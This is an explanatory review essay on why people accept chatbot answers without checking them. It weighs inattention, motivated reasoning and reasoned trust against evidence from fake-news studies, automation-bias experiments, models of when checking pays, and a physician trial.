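# Why people accept chatbot answers uncritically: inattention or motivated reasoning

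## The dispute over why people believe false headlines

Chatbots are programs, such as ChatGPT, that reply to questions in ordinary language. People often adopt their answers, right or wrong, without checking them. This is uncritical acceptance when the answer's chance of error and the stakes justify more scrutiny. Psychologists have several explanations for it. The inattention account holds that people accept wrong answers because they don't put effort into checking them. The motivated reasoning account holds that a wish to reach a particular conclusion, often one that suits the person's group, steers their thinking. The reasoned trust account holds that users follow a source because of their own estimate of how often it is right, which may be sound or badly off.

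Inattention and motivated reasoning are much older ideas than chatbots. They became direct rivals after the 2016 US presidential election, when researchers tried to explain why people had believed fabricated news stories on social media. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, cite a count in which the top 20 fake stories drew more likes, comments and shares on Facebook than the top 20 real ones in the three months before the vote. The tests and statistics from that dispute, and its arguments over what counts as bias, now appear in research on chatbots.

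### Fast and slow thinking

The inattention account is based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. System 1 thinking is intuitive, and mostly fast and automatic. System 2 thinking is deliberate and analytic. It is slow and uses working memory, the limited store in which a person holds a problem while working on it. It also takes effort, which people tend to avoid.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures how readily someone makes the effort to check an intuitive answer. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and test-takers have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, and 65% of people gave that answer in one sample that Pennycook and Rand cite. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so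 the correct answer is five cents. Most adults can do this arithmetic, so the usual interpretation is that people who get it wrong didn't check their answer.

Critics of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) argue that it measures skill with numbers more than a disposition to stop and think. Pennycook and Rand reply that CRT scores predict outcomes such as religious belief and moral judgments even after researchers control for numeracy and general ability, though they grant that the test partly measures numeracy.

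### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Ziva Kunda gave the modern statement of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguishes two goals that a person can bring to a question: an accuracy goal, which is to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion.

Wanting to be accurate generally makes people think more carefully. Subjects who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But this requirement made no difference when experimenters announced it only after subjects had taken in the information. Wanting to be right also doesn't help people who don't know a better method. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details than others did, and their predictions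 were worse as a result.

A directional goal affects what people remember and how they argue. A student who wants to believe in a bright academic future may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may construct a theory about why their personality suits university. The student then feels justified, without noticing that other memories would have supported the opposite view. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase taken from earlier work. People need a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and when they cannot make one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

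A directional goal may also change how much people think. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, describe a view on which people accept welcome claims quickly and scrutinize only unwelcome ones. On this view, the two explanations are harder to tell apart, because a partisan who quickly accepts a false story that favors their party behaves just like someone who isn't paying attention. The two people differ only in how they treat a story that favors the other side.

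Researchers therefore asked what happens when people reflect more. A headline is congruent if it favours the reader's own side, and discernment is the difference between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones. If inattention is the cause, people who reflect more should show better discernment, whether or not the headlines are congruent. If people use their reasoning to rationalise, the best reasoners should be the best at rationalising, and more reflection should widen the gap between the parties' beliefs.

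That second prediction belongs to a strong version of the theory, "motivated System 2 reasoning", which the Yale legal scholar Dan Kahan developed. Kunda's account does not require it, because a bias could come from motive even if it were the same size in careful and careless thinkers. Much of the later confusion comes from treating evidence against Kahan's version as evidence against motivated reasoning in general.

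### The gun-ban experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, supplied the best-known evidence for the strong version. In 2013 they showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what it meant. Some subjects read that the study concerned a new cream for skin rashes. Others read that it concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers stayed the same throughout, and the experimenters swapped the column labels to change which conclusion was correct. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, who later reran the task, spell out the figures, which in one skin-cream version give this table:

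| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Subjects did not see the last column. The correct comparison is between the two proportions, and by that measure the people who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that subjects who only compared 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, would wrongly conclude that the cream works. Of all subjects, 59% picked the wrong answer.

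The subjects also took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, which included the three original CRT puzzles. On the skin cream, numeracy helped people of all political views, although the top tenth of scorers were the only group in which 75% got it right. On the handgun ban, it helped mainly when the correct answer suited the subject's politics. In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, a highly numerate conservative Republican was 21 percentage points more likely than a less numerate one to read the table correctly when it showed crime going up under the ban. When the table showed crime going down, the advantage was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For liberal Democrats, the advantage was 32 points when crime went down and 11 points, again within the margin of error, when it went up. Partisans were more likely to read the table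 correctly when the data supported their side, by 25 points at low numeracy and 45 points at high numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues explain the pattern by personal incentives. One citizen's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, but that citizen can lose friends and standing by holding the wrong one. So it can make sense for each person to hold the group's view, even if the public ends up worse informed. In their interpretation, numerate partisans did the hard calculation when the easy answer went against their side, but when it suited them they stopped early and made errors they were capable of avoiding.

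### "Lazy, not biased"

Pennycook and Rand studied the question using fake news. In January 2017 they showed 802 people, recruited through the online work platform Mechanical Turk, 15 real and 15 fabricated headlines in the format of Facebook posts. A third of each set favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans and the rest were not about politics. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and then answered seven CRT items. A second study that summer used 24 political headlines and 2,644 people, bringing the total to 3,446.

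Participants with higher CRT scores put less faith in fake news that favoured their own side, whereas Kahan's account predicts that they would put more faith in it. Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, the correlation between CRT score and belief in pro-Democratic fake headlines was −0.25 in the first study and −0.20 in the second. Among supporters of Donald Trump, the correlation for pro-Republican fake headlines was −0.08 in the first study, which was not statistically significant, and −0.14 in the second. Higher CRT scores were also associated with better discernment for every combination of reader and headline, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.28. These effects are modest but typical for research on individual differences. On average, participants in both camps were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the headlines favoured their own side than when they did not.

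A further analysis examined how the link between CRT scores and belief varied across headlines. People with higher scores were more likely to disbelieve headlines that a separate group of raters found implausible, and more likely to believe those the raters found plausible. Plausibility predicted the strength of the link very well (correlations of 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters), while the headline's partisan slant predicted almost nothing. This is a reason for caution in applying the conclusion to chatbots, because most of the false headlines were outlandish and a wrong chatbot answer may not be. If reflective people rely on plausibility, it will help them less with a false claim that reads like a true one. The study included too few highly plausible headlines to show how much less.

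Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that their samples were not nationally representative. They also report Kahan's suggestion that rating the accuracy of headline after headline may have made people more objective than they would be on Facebook, much as a short reminder about accuracy might. They conclude that a failure to think makes people believe fake news, but correlations with CRT scores alone cannot establish this causal claim. Ross, Rand and Pennycook (2021), in *Beyond "fake news"*, cite later experiments that support it, in which time pressure and a distracting mental task made people believe more fake headlines, whichever political side the headlines favoured.

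Ross and colleagues also addressed the concern that fabricated stories are too silly for people to rationalise. They added hyperpartisan headlines, which describe a real event in a slanted way. One was about Trump saying "stupid things" on Fox but left out what he said. Among 1,973 Americans, they found no evidence that analytic thinkers were more likely to judge slanted headlines that matched their politics as accurate and unbiased. In most cases, analytic thinkers were better at telling true headlines from both slanted and false ones.

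### Whether the gun-ban result holds up

Other teams had meanwhile repeated the gun-ban experiment, but most did not reproduce its result. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues showed 1,114 people tables about masks, lockdowns and vaccines and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans in any scenario. Kahan and Peters had blamed earlier failures on small convenience samples, arguing that detecting the effect requires a large, representative sample of Americans.

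To meet that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was good enough. They used the original numbers with five disputed topics. Numeracy improved performance by almost the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited the participant's politics (the coefficients were 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the results leaned in the opposite direction from Kahan's. The less numerate half did 19 points better when the answer suited their politics and the more numerate half only 2 points better, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

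I would not call this a defeat for motivated reasoning as such, and neither do Stagnaro and colleagues.

The results did not support the claim that skilled reasoners are the most biased, but across the five topics, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer favoured their side.

Yu and Opfer's results complicate this a little. Among 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers, they found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by political identity, but did find it when they sorted them by prior attitude to gun control. Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numeracy strengthened the influence of prior beliefs. Their sample was larger and more representative, and Yu and Opfer's subjects performed at about the level of guessing, so Stagnaro's negative result deserves more weight. Yu and Opfer also found that drawing the same data on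 number lines raised accuracy by 75%, whether or not the data suited the reader's politics.

### Bias and discernment are different quantities

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates two things that a simple count of errors combines. Sensitivity is how well a person tells true items from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing an item must be before the person believes it. In this framework, partisan bias is a lower threshold for items that fit the person's politics than for items that conflict with them.

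Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true headlines and 50% of false ones when they favour her side, but 50% of true ones and 20% of false ones when they favour the other side. The usual measure of sensitivity, or how well she tells true headlines from false ones, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true headlines she accepts, F is the share of false headlines she accepts, and z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. Her d′ is 0.84 for both sets of headlines, even though she accepts false headlines two and a half times as often when they favour her side.

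This weakens part of the case in *Lazy, not biased*. People can discern well among congruent headlines and still have a large partisan bias, and Pennycook and Rand's participants did rate fake news as more accurate when it favoured their own side. The finding about the CRT held up when Stafford recalculated the results from the raw data using d′. Sensitivity again rose with CRT scores, and even the least reflective participants had some ability to tell real from fake. Most participants still rated at least one fake story as accurate, which contradicts Kahan's suggestion that nobody really falls for fake news.

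Bertram Gawronski, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has taken the distinction furthest. In his study with Nyx Ng and Dillon Luke, the ability to tell true from false played only a small part in who fell for misinformation, according to PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility*. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes work by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues in which partisan bias was stronger for real news than for fake. Across parties and levels of education, people were more likely to reject true news that went against their politics than to believe false news that supported them. Research on fake news alone would therefore miss some of the harm this bias does.

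### When prior beliefs look like motives

A lower threshold for believing claims that fit one's politics still does not prove a motive. Democrats and Republicans want different things to be true, but they also already believe different things, partly because they read different news. Someone who has long believed that gun bans reduce crime has a reason to doubt a study that finds the opposite, even with no stake in the matter. In 1990, Kunda recorded the same objection, already more than a decade old, that people might draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed more plausible to them.

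Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticize the field's two standard experiments in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In one, researchers describe the same study with a welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or a hostile party. Both changes affect the reader's motivation, but they also affect how well the information fits the reader's existing beliefs or how much reason the reader has to trust the source. In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), they extend the criticism to experiments on skilled reasoners, where group identity and prior factual beliefs often go together.

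Researchers can try to separate prior beliefs from political motives by measuring both. When Stagnaro and colleagues added prior beliefs to their model, accuracy was 6 points higher when the correct answer matched those beliefs and still 8 points higher when it matched the subject's politics. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Both answers helped predict how harshly people judged a study's methods. But Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may hold a belief because they want it to be true, so controlling for the belief would also remove some of the motive's effect.

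Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, separated identity from prior knowledge by giving people a new identity at random. A sham personality test placed participants on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, and they then judged statements such as one about which country had produced more Nobel Prize winners. Because assignment was random, the teams could not differ systematically in what they knew. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* explains, participants still accepted statements that flattered their own team more readily, and the shift was in their threshold for acceptance. This is good evidence that identity can bias belief even without differences in prior knowledge. It doesn't show how much of the bias between real parties comes from identity, since members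 of a real party also share years of news and argument.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now defend either explanation alone. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that desires and prior beliefs combine to produce biased judgments. They call the evidence on deliberation mixed, with some studies finding less bias in careful reasoners, some finding more, and some recent ones finding no stable differences between individuals. They also cite evidence that incentives and reminders to be accurate can somewhat reduce motivated reasoning.

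The newest experiments separate the effect of thinking harder from the effect of knowing more. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, studied party cues, which tell voters where their party stands on a policy. A common theory holds that voters use these cues as shortcuts and rely on them less when they think harder or know more. In two large experiments, information about the policy weakened the cues' influence, but effortful thinking by itself did not. This result fits poorly with a simple inattention account, but it may not apply to false headlines, which make factual claims rather than guide opinion as party cues do.

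Outside the laboratory, too, people seem to check claims mainly against what they already believe. During Australia's 2025 federal election, *People rely on their existing political beliefs to identify election misinformation* (2026) followed 38 people who kept a digital diary of political misinformation and explained each of their 254 examples. Their most common reason for calling something false, at 28%, was that it contradicted their existing knowledge, followed by perceived bias at 22%. The sample is tiny, and the diary doesn't show whether that knowledge was accurate. Still, this habit is of little use to people asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, because they know little that a wrong answer could contradict.

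## When is accepting a chatbot's answer uncritical?

People often consult a chatbot so that they can take its word for something they don't know. Whether doing so is uncritical depends on the chance of error and the stakes. Using a synonym it suggests without checking carries little risk. But someone who asks how much medicine to give a child, and acts on the reply without reading the packet, has accepted it uncritically even if the dose turns out to be right.

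### Deference, delegation and persuasion

A patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without reading the clinical trials if doctors are usually right and the patient couldn't judge the trials anyway. Deferring to a chatbot can be sensible for the same reason. It stops being sensible when the user has no grounds for thinking the chatbot is reliable on that kind of question, or when an easy check would prevent a serious loss.

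People can also hand over a task without being uncritical. Psychologists call using outside aids to save mental effort "cognitive offloading". Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, notes that people have long offloaded thinking to notes, maps and calculators, usually with good results. A shopkeeper who adds up a bill on a calculator still chooses which numbers to enter, and would notice if a loaf of bread came to £4,000. Alam cites Shaw and Nave, who distinguish this kind of delegation from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

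Users may also change their minds because the chatbot gave them good reasons. A person who follows an argument and weighs its premises has scrutinised it, even if one of the premises later proves false. An experiment that records only people's opinions before and after a chat cannot distinguish such scrutiny from uncritical acceptance, because the user ends up agreeing with the chatbot's answer in both cases.

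### Follow rates for right and wrong answers

Following a single wrong answer doesn't show that a user accepted it uncritically. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and a user with no other information always follows it. She will adopt a wrong answer about once in twenty questions, but she would make more mistakes if she overrode it at random. A high overall follow rate is also weak evidence of uncritical acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that people can do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it.

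The follow rate is the share of consulted answers that a user adopts. Researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. The gap between the two follow rates shows how well users tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave participants advice that was right on 75% of trials. They followed about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, and roughly two thirds of their rejections were mistakes. They followed 68% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice under one interface, compared with 77% and 65% under another. The second interface led to more correct decisions because most of the advice was right, but people were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who looked only at the wrong advice would conclude that the second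 interface had made people more gullible.

People might also have reached the same wrong answer without help. To rule this out, experimenters can ask for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that this design comes from research on human advisers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice.

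By a similar measure, over-reliance can be the smaller problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help and found that they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice. Wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, though the rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. The study may understate over-reliance in ordinary use, because the teams had to give their own answer first and so had already thought about the question.

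Even a user who follows right and wrong answers at the same rate may be acting reasonably, if the errors cause less trouble than checking would.

### When checking pays

Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *s* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *C* the cost of the check. A user who doesn't check can expect to lose *qL*. A user who checks pays *C* and still suffers the loss when the check fails, which comes to *C* + *q*(1 − *s*)*L* on average. Checking is the better choice when

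*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

or, put another way, when the loss is greater than *C* / (*q* × *s*).

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a three-minute check catches 80% of errors. The user should check only if an error would take more than 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 minutes to fix, or would do harm that the user considers equally bad. If 20% of answers are wrong, this threshold falls to about 19 minutes. An error about who directed a film will usually fall below both thresholds, but an error about a tax deadline may well exceed them.

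Whether a check is worthwhile depends as much on the chance of catching an error as on the chance that there is one. A newcomer to a subject who checks an answer by rereading it might catch one error in ten. At a 5% error rate, a three-minute reread would save time on average only if an undetected error wasted more than ten hours. Looking the answer up in an independent source may take a different amount of time and have a different chance of catching an error. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Staff can quickly check a figure that an AI has copied from a form, but checking a judgment takes nearly as long as making it.

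*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) extends the rule to cases where a worker who catches an error must spend time redoing the task and may fail again. If redoing it takes ten minutes and always works, the thresholds above rise from 75 to 85 minutes and from 19 to 29 minutes.

In their model, people can also check too little without any bias or false belief. Workers weigh the time a check takes against what they themselves would lose from an error, but an employer or client may bear most of the loss. Suppose 5% of answers contain an error that would waste 20 minutes of the worker's time and ten hours of the client's. A three-minute check would save the worker at most one minute on average, but it could save the client up to 30. Kahan and colleagues' explanation of partisan reasoning about gun control has the same structure, because each person benefits from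 a choice whose harm falls mostly on others. If the stakes include everyone's losses, a worker who skips the check accepts the answer uncritically, even though skipping it is in their own interest.

### What more accurate models change

Error rates of 20% and 5% are realistic for recent chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% of those from the thinking version of GPT-5, a 2025 model.

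Error rates have since fallen further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant, a model it replaced. OpenAI used prompts chosen to provoke errors and warns that the results are not everyday error rates. They also can't be combined with the GPT-5 figures, which come from different prompts. But a 60% cut multiplies the threshold for checking by 2.5, whatever the starting error rate. In the example, the 19-minute threshold becomes 47 minutes and the 75-minute threshold becomes just over three hours, so many answers that were once worth checking no longer are.

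The case for skipping checks holds only where the error rate is low. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major AI models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. At that rate, a three-minute check is worthwhile if an error would waste about seven minutes or more. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. A user who judged financial or voting answers by the chatbot's record on everyday questions would check far too little.

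*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a user who chooses how long to check a draft, on the assumption that longer checks catch more errors. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but wastes ten hours if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. By Lijo's formula, the best check lasts about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts are wrong and 9 minutes when 5% are. In both cases, errors remain in about 0.85% of the finished work. The more accurate chatbot saves the user time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, because the user checks for less time. The work improves only when the chatbot's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the user stops checking.

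A user also needs evidence that the error rate is that low. Lijo calculates that the user would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find them all correct to be 95% confident of this.

Underestimating the error rate does more harm than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, 20% of drafts are wrong but the user believes only 2% are. The user saves about 12 minutes on each task, but the extra errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions about how checking works.

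### Reasoned trust

According to the reasoned trust account, people accept a chatbot's answers uncritically because they misjudge how accurate it is. Someone who has had a hundred good answers about recipes may then trust an answer about pensions. This person has generalised too far, but isn't necessarily lazy or hoping for a particular answer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none.

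Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources and more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, right or wrong. When people thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they turned to ordinary websites more often and were more likely to reject both its right and wrong answers.

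Reasoned trust predicts this when people's estimates are poor. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, and asked about each question's difficulty after people had answered it. People might have rated a question as hard because they had just found a website contradicting the chatbot. A dislike of effort could also explain why some people never checked.

Checking ordinary websites also did not predict accuracy, probably in part because the researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict.

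Yazan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's warmth increases over-reliance. Half their participants used a chatbot with a warm style, full of emojis and enthusiasm, which is no evidence of accuracy. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people using a neutral chatbot did. However, the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may simply make people follow a chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong.

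### What each account predicts

The table below lists what each account predicts if it is the main cause of uncritical acceptance. For chatbot answers, congruence also includes agreement with the user's prior view. Need for cognition is a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking.

| | Inattention | Motivated reasoning | Reasoned trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows wrong answers most | People with low scores on the CRT or need for cognition, and people in a hurry | People whose views or group the answer favours | People who overestimate the chatbot's accuracy |
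| Whether congruence matters | Little | A lot: users accept congruent answers too easily and reject others too easily | Only as evidence: an answer that contradicts what the user believes seems more likely to be wrong |
| More reflection | Users follow fewer wrong answers | No reliable improvement, and more bias in Kahan's version | Little change, unless users recall something relevant |
| Higher stakes | More checking | Less bias if users gain by being accurate, more if their group's standing is at stake | More checking, where users think an error is possible |
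| Evidence about reliability | Little change, unless it prompts users to check | Users believe it when it suits them | Users follow the chatbot more or less often, in line with the evidence |

Some of these results would not distinguish between the accounts. Checking more when the stakes are higher fits both inattention and reasoned trust. Low effort alone doesn't show inattention either, because a user who trusts the chatbot has a reason not to check. If people accept congruent answers more readily, it is hard to tell whether motives or prior beliefs are responsible, as in research on headlines. Testing how people respond to evidence about reliability is more useful. If they stop following a chatbot once they learn that it is often wrong on a subject, misplaced trust was probably part of why they followed it.

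In a study Lijo discusses, researchers gave management consultants a task chosen to be just beyond what an AI model could do well. Consultants who had the model worked faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little reason to check in an experiment where mistakes had few consequences for them. Lijo points out that researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate.

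### How often people check

Browsing records give some idea of what people do outside experiments. In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app track their web use. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after visiting a page with a summary (26% against 16%). Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that these differences remained after they allowed for the wording of the search and each user's habits.

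Google dismissed the Pew study as methodologically flawed and based on unrepresentative searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The researchers also reran the searches in April to collect the summaries, so some users may have seen a different summary or none when they first searched.

Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Without a summary, people often click on a result just to get the answer, so the drop from 15% to 8% is not a drop in checking. The 1% figure is a better measure, but someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to open the source. The browsing data don't include how much was at stake or whether the summaries were right, so we can't tell from them how much of this acceptance was uncritical. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where the questions were hard and participants earned a small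 reward for accuracy, 41% consulted ordinary websites every time.

Chat logs show some of the checking that people do within a conversation. For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions than in other conversations, but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need less scrutiny, but notes that users may also test a program elsewhere, which the chat would not show. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it omits people who asked one question and took the answer.

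Surveys can cover checking that happens elsewhere, but they rely on self-reports. In a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, summarised by Alam, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when using it. This is consistent with reasoned trust. If the AI was reliable on their tasks, some of them may have been right to check less.

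## Inattention: accepting an answer without checking it

Evidence on the inattention account goes back to aviation psychologists, who studied people's failure to check machines decades before ChatGPT. They called it automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Their experiments had an advantage over many chatbot studies because the correct information was always on the screen.

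### Errors in the cockpit

Automation bias produces omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to report it, as when someone asks a chatbot for the risks in a contract and overlooks a clause the chatbot left out. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. Copying a wrong deadline from the chatbot's summary is an example. Follow rates measure only commission errors, because a user can't adopt an answer that the chatbot never gave.

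*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Those without the computer did better. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this kind. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

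Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the gauges or the map contradicted each instruction. The aid raised the average score from about 84 correct responses to 89 because it was right about the other 88 events. Like a fairly accurate chatbot, it helped people overall but led them into errors they would rarely have made alone.

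*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes such errors to how people divide their attention. Complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, appears when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Skitka's students were in that position because the joystick needed constant correction. If they had shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but Skitka found no significant improvement. The students with the aid also reported working just as hard as those without it.

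Unlike pilots, people who ask a chatbot a question are usually not busy with another demanding task. If they don't check the answer, it is more likely because they don't think checking is worth the effort than because another task has taken their attention. The cockpit studies may therefore apply best to people who use a chatbot while busy with something else.

### Not looking, or looking and disregarding

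A student who obeys a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead, which would be misplaced trust rather than inattention. To separate these possibilities, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which they could not overlook either source. In it, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot must decide which engine to shut down. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

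Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar scenario about a car with an engine warning, 69 students averaged −0.01. Skitka concludes that people who obey wrong instructions in the simulator usually haven't checked the other instruments.

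This evidence is indirect because the students in the scenarios weren't operating a joystick and could compare two stated percentages at leisure. In the simulator, someone could glance at a gauge, see that it didn't match the aid and still doubt their own reading.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly, so the difference may come from the kind of pilot who feels accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. People may sincerely believe they have checked something when they haven't, which is a reason to distrust surveys that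 ask users how often they verify a chatbot's answers.

Telling people to check did little good either. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. The number of wrong instructions they obeyed did not detectably change with a second crew member, with training that told them they must verify every instruction, or with the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one. Only training about automation bias and its two kinds of error reduced that number. Students who received it obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. They may have tried harder, or they may have come to expect more wrong instructions.

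### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians who had learned about AI's weaknesses would still follow its mistakes.

In the summer of 2025, researchers gave the trial's 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, alongside their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

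Graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap arose even though some physicians in the second group never saw the errors.

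Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. It also can't show that they were inattentive, because a physician might carefully consider a plausible but wrong diagnosis and still accept it.

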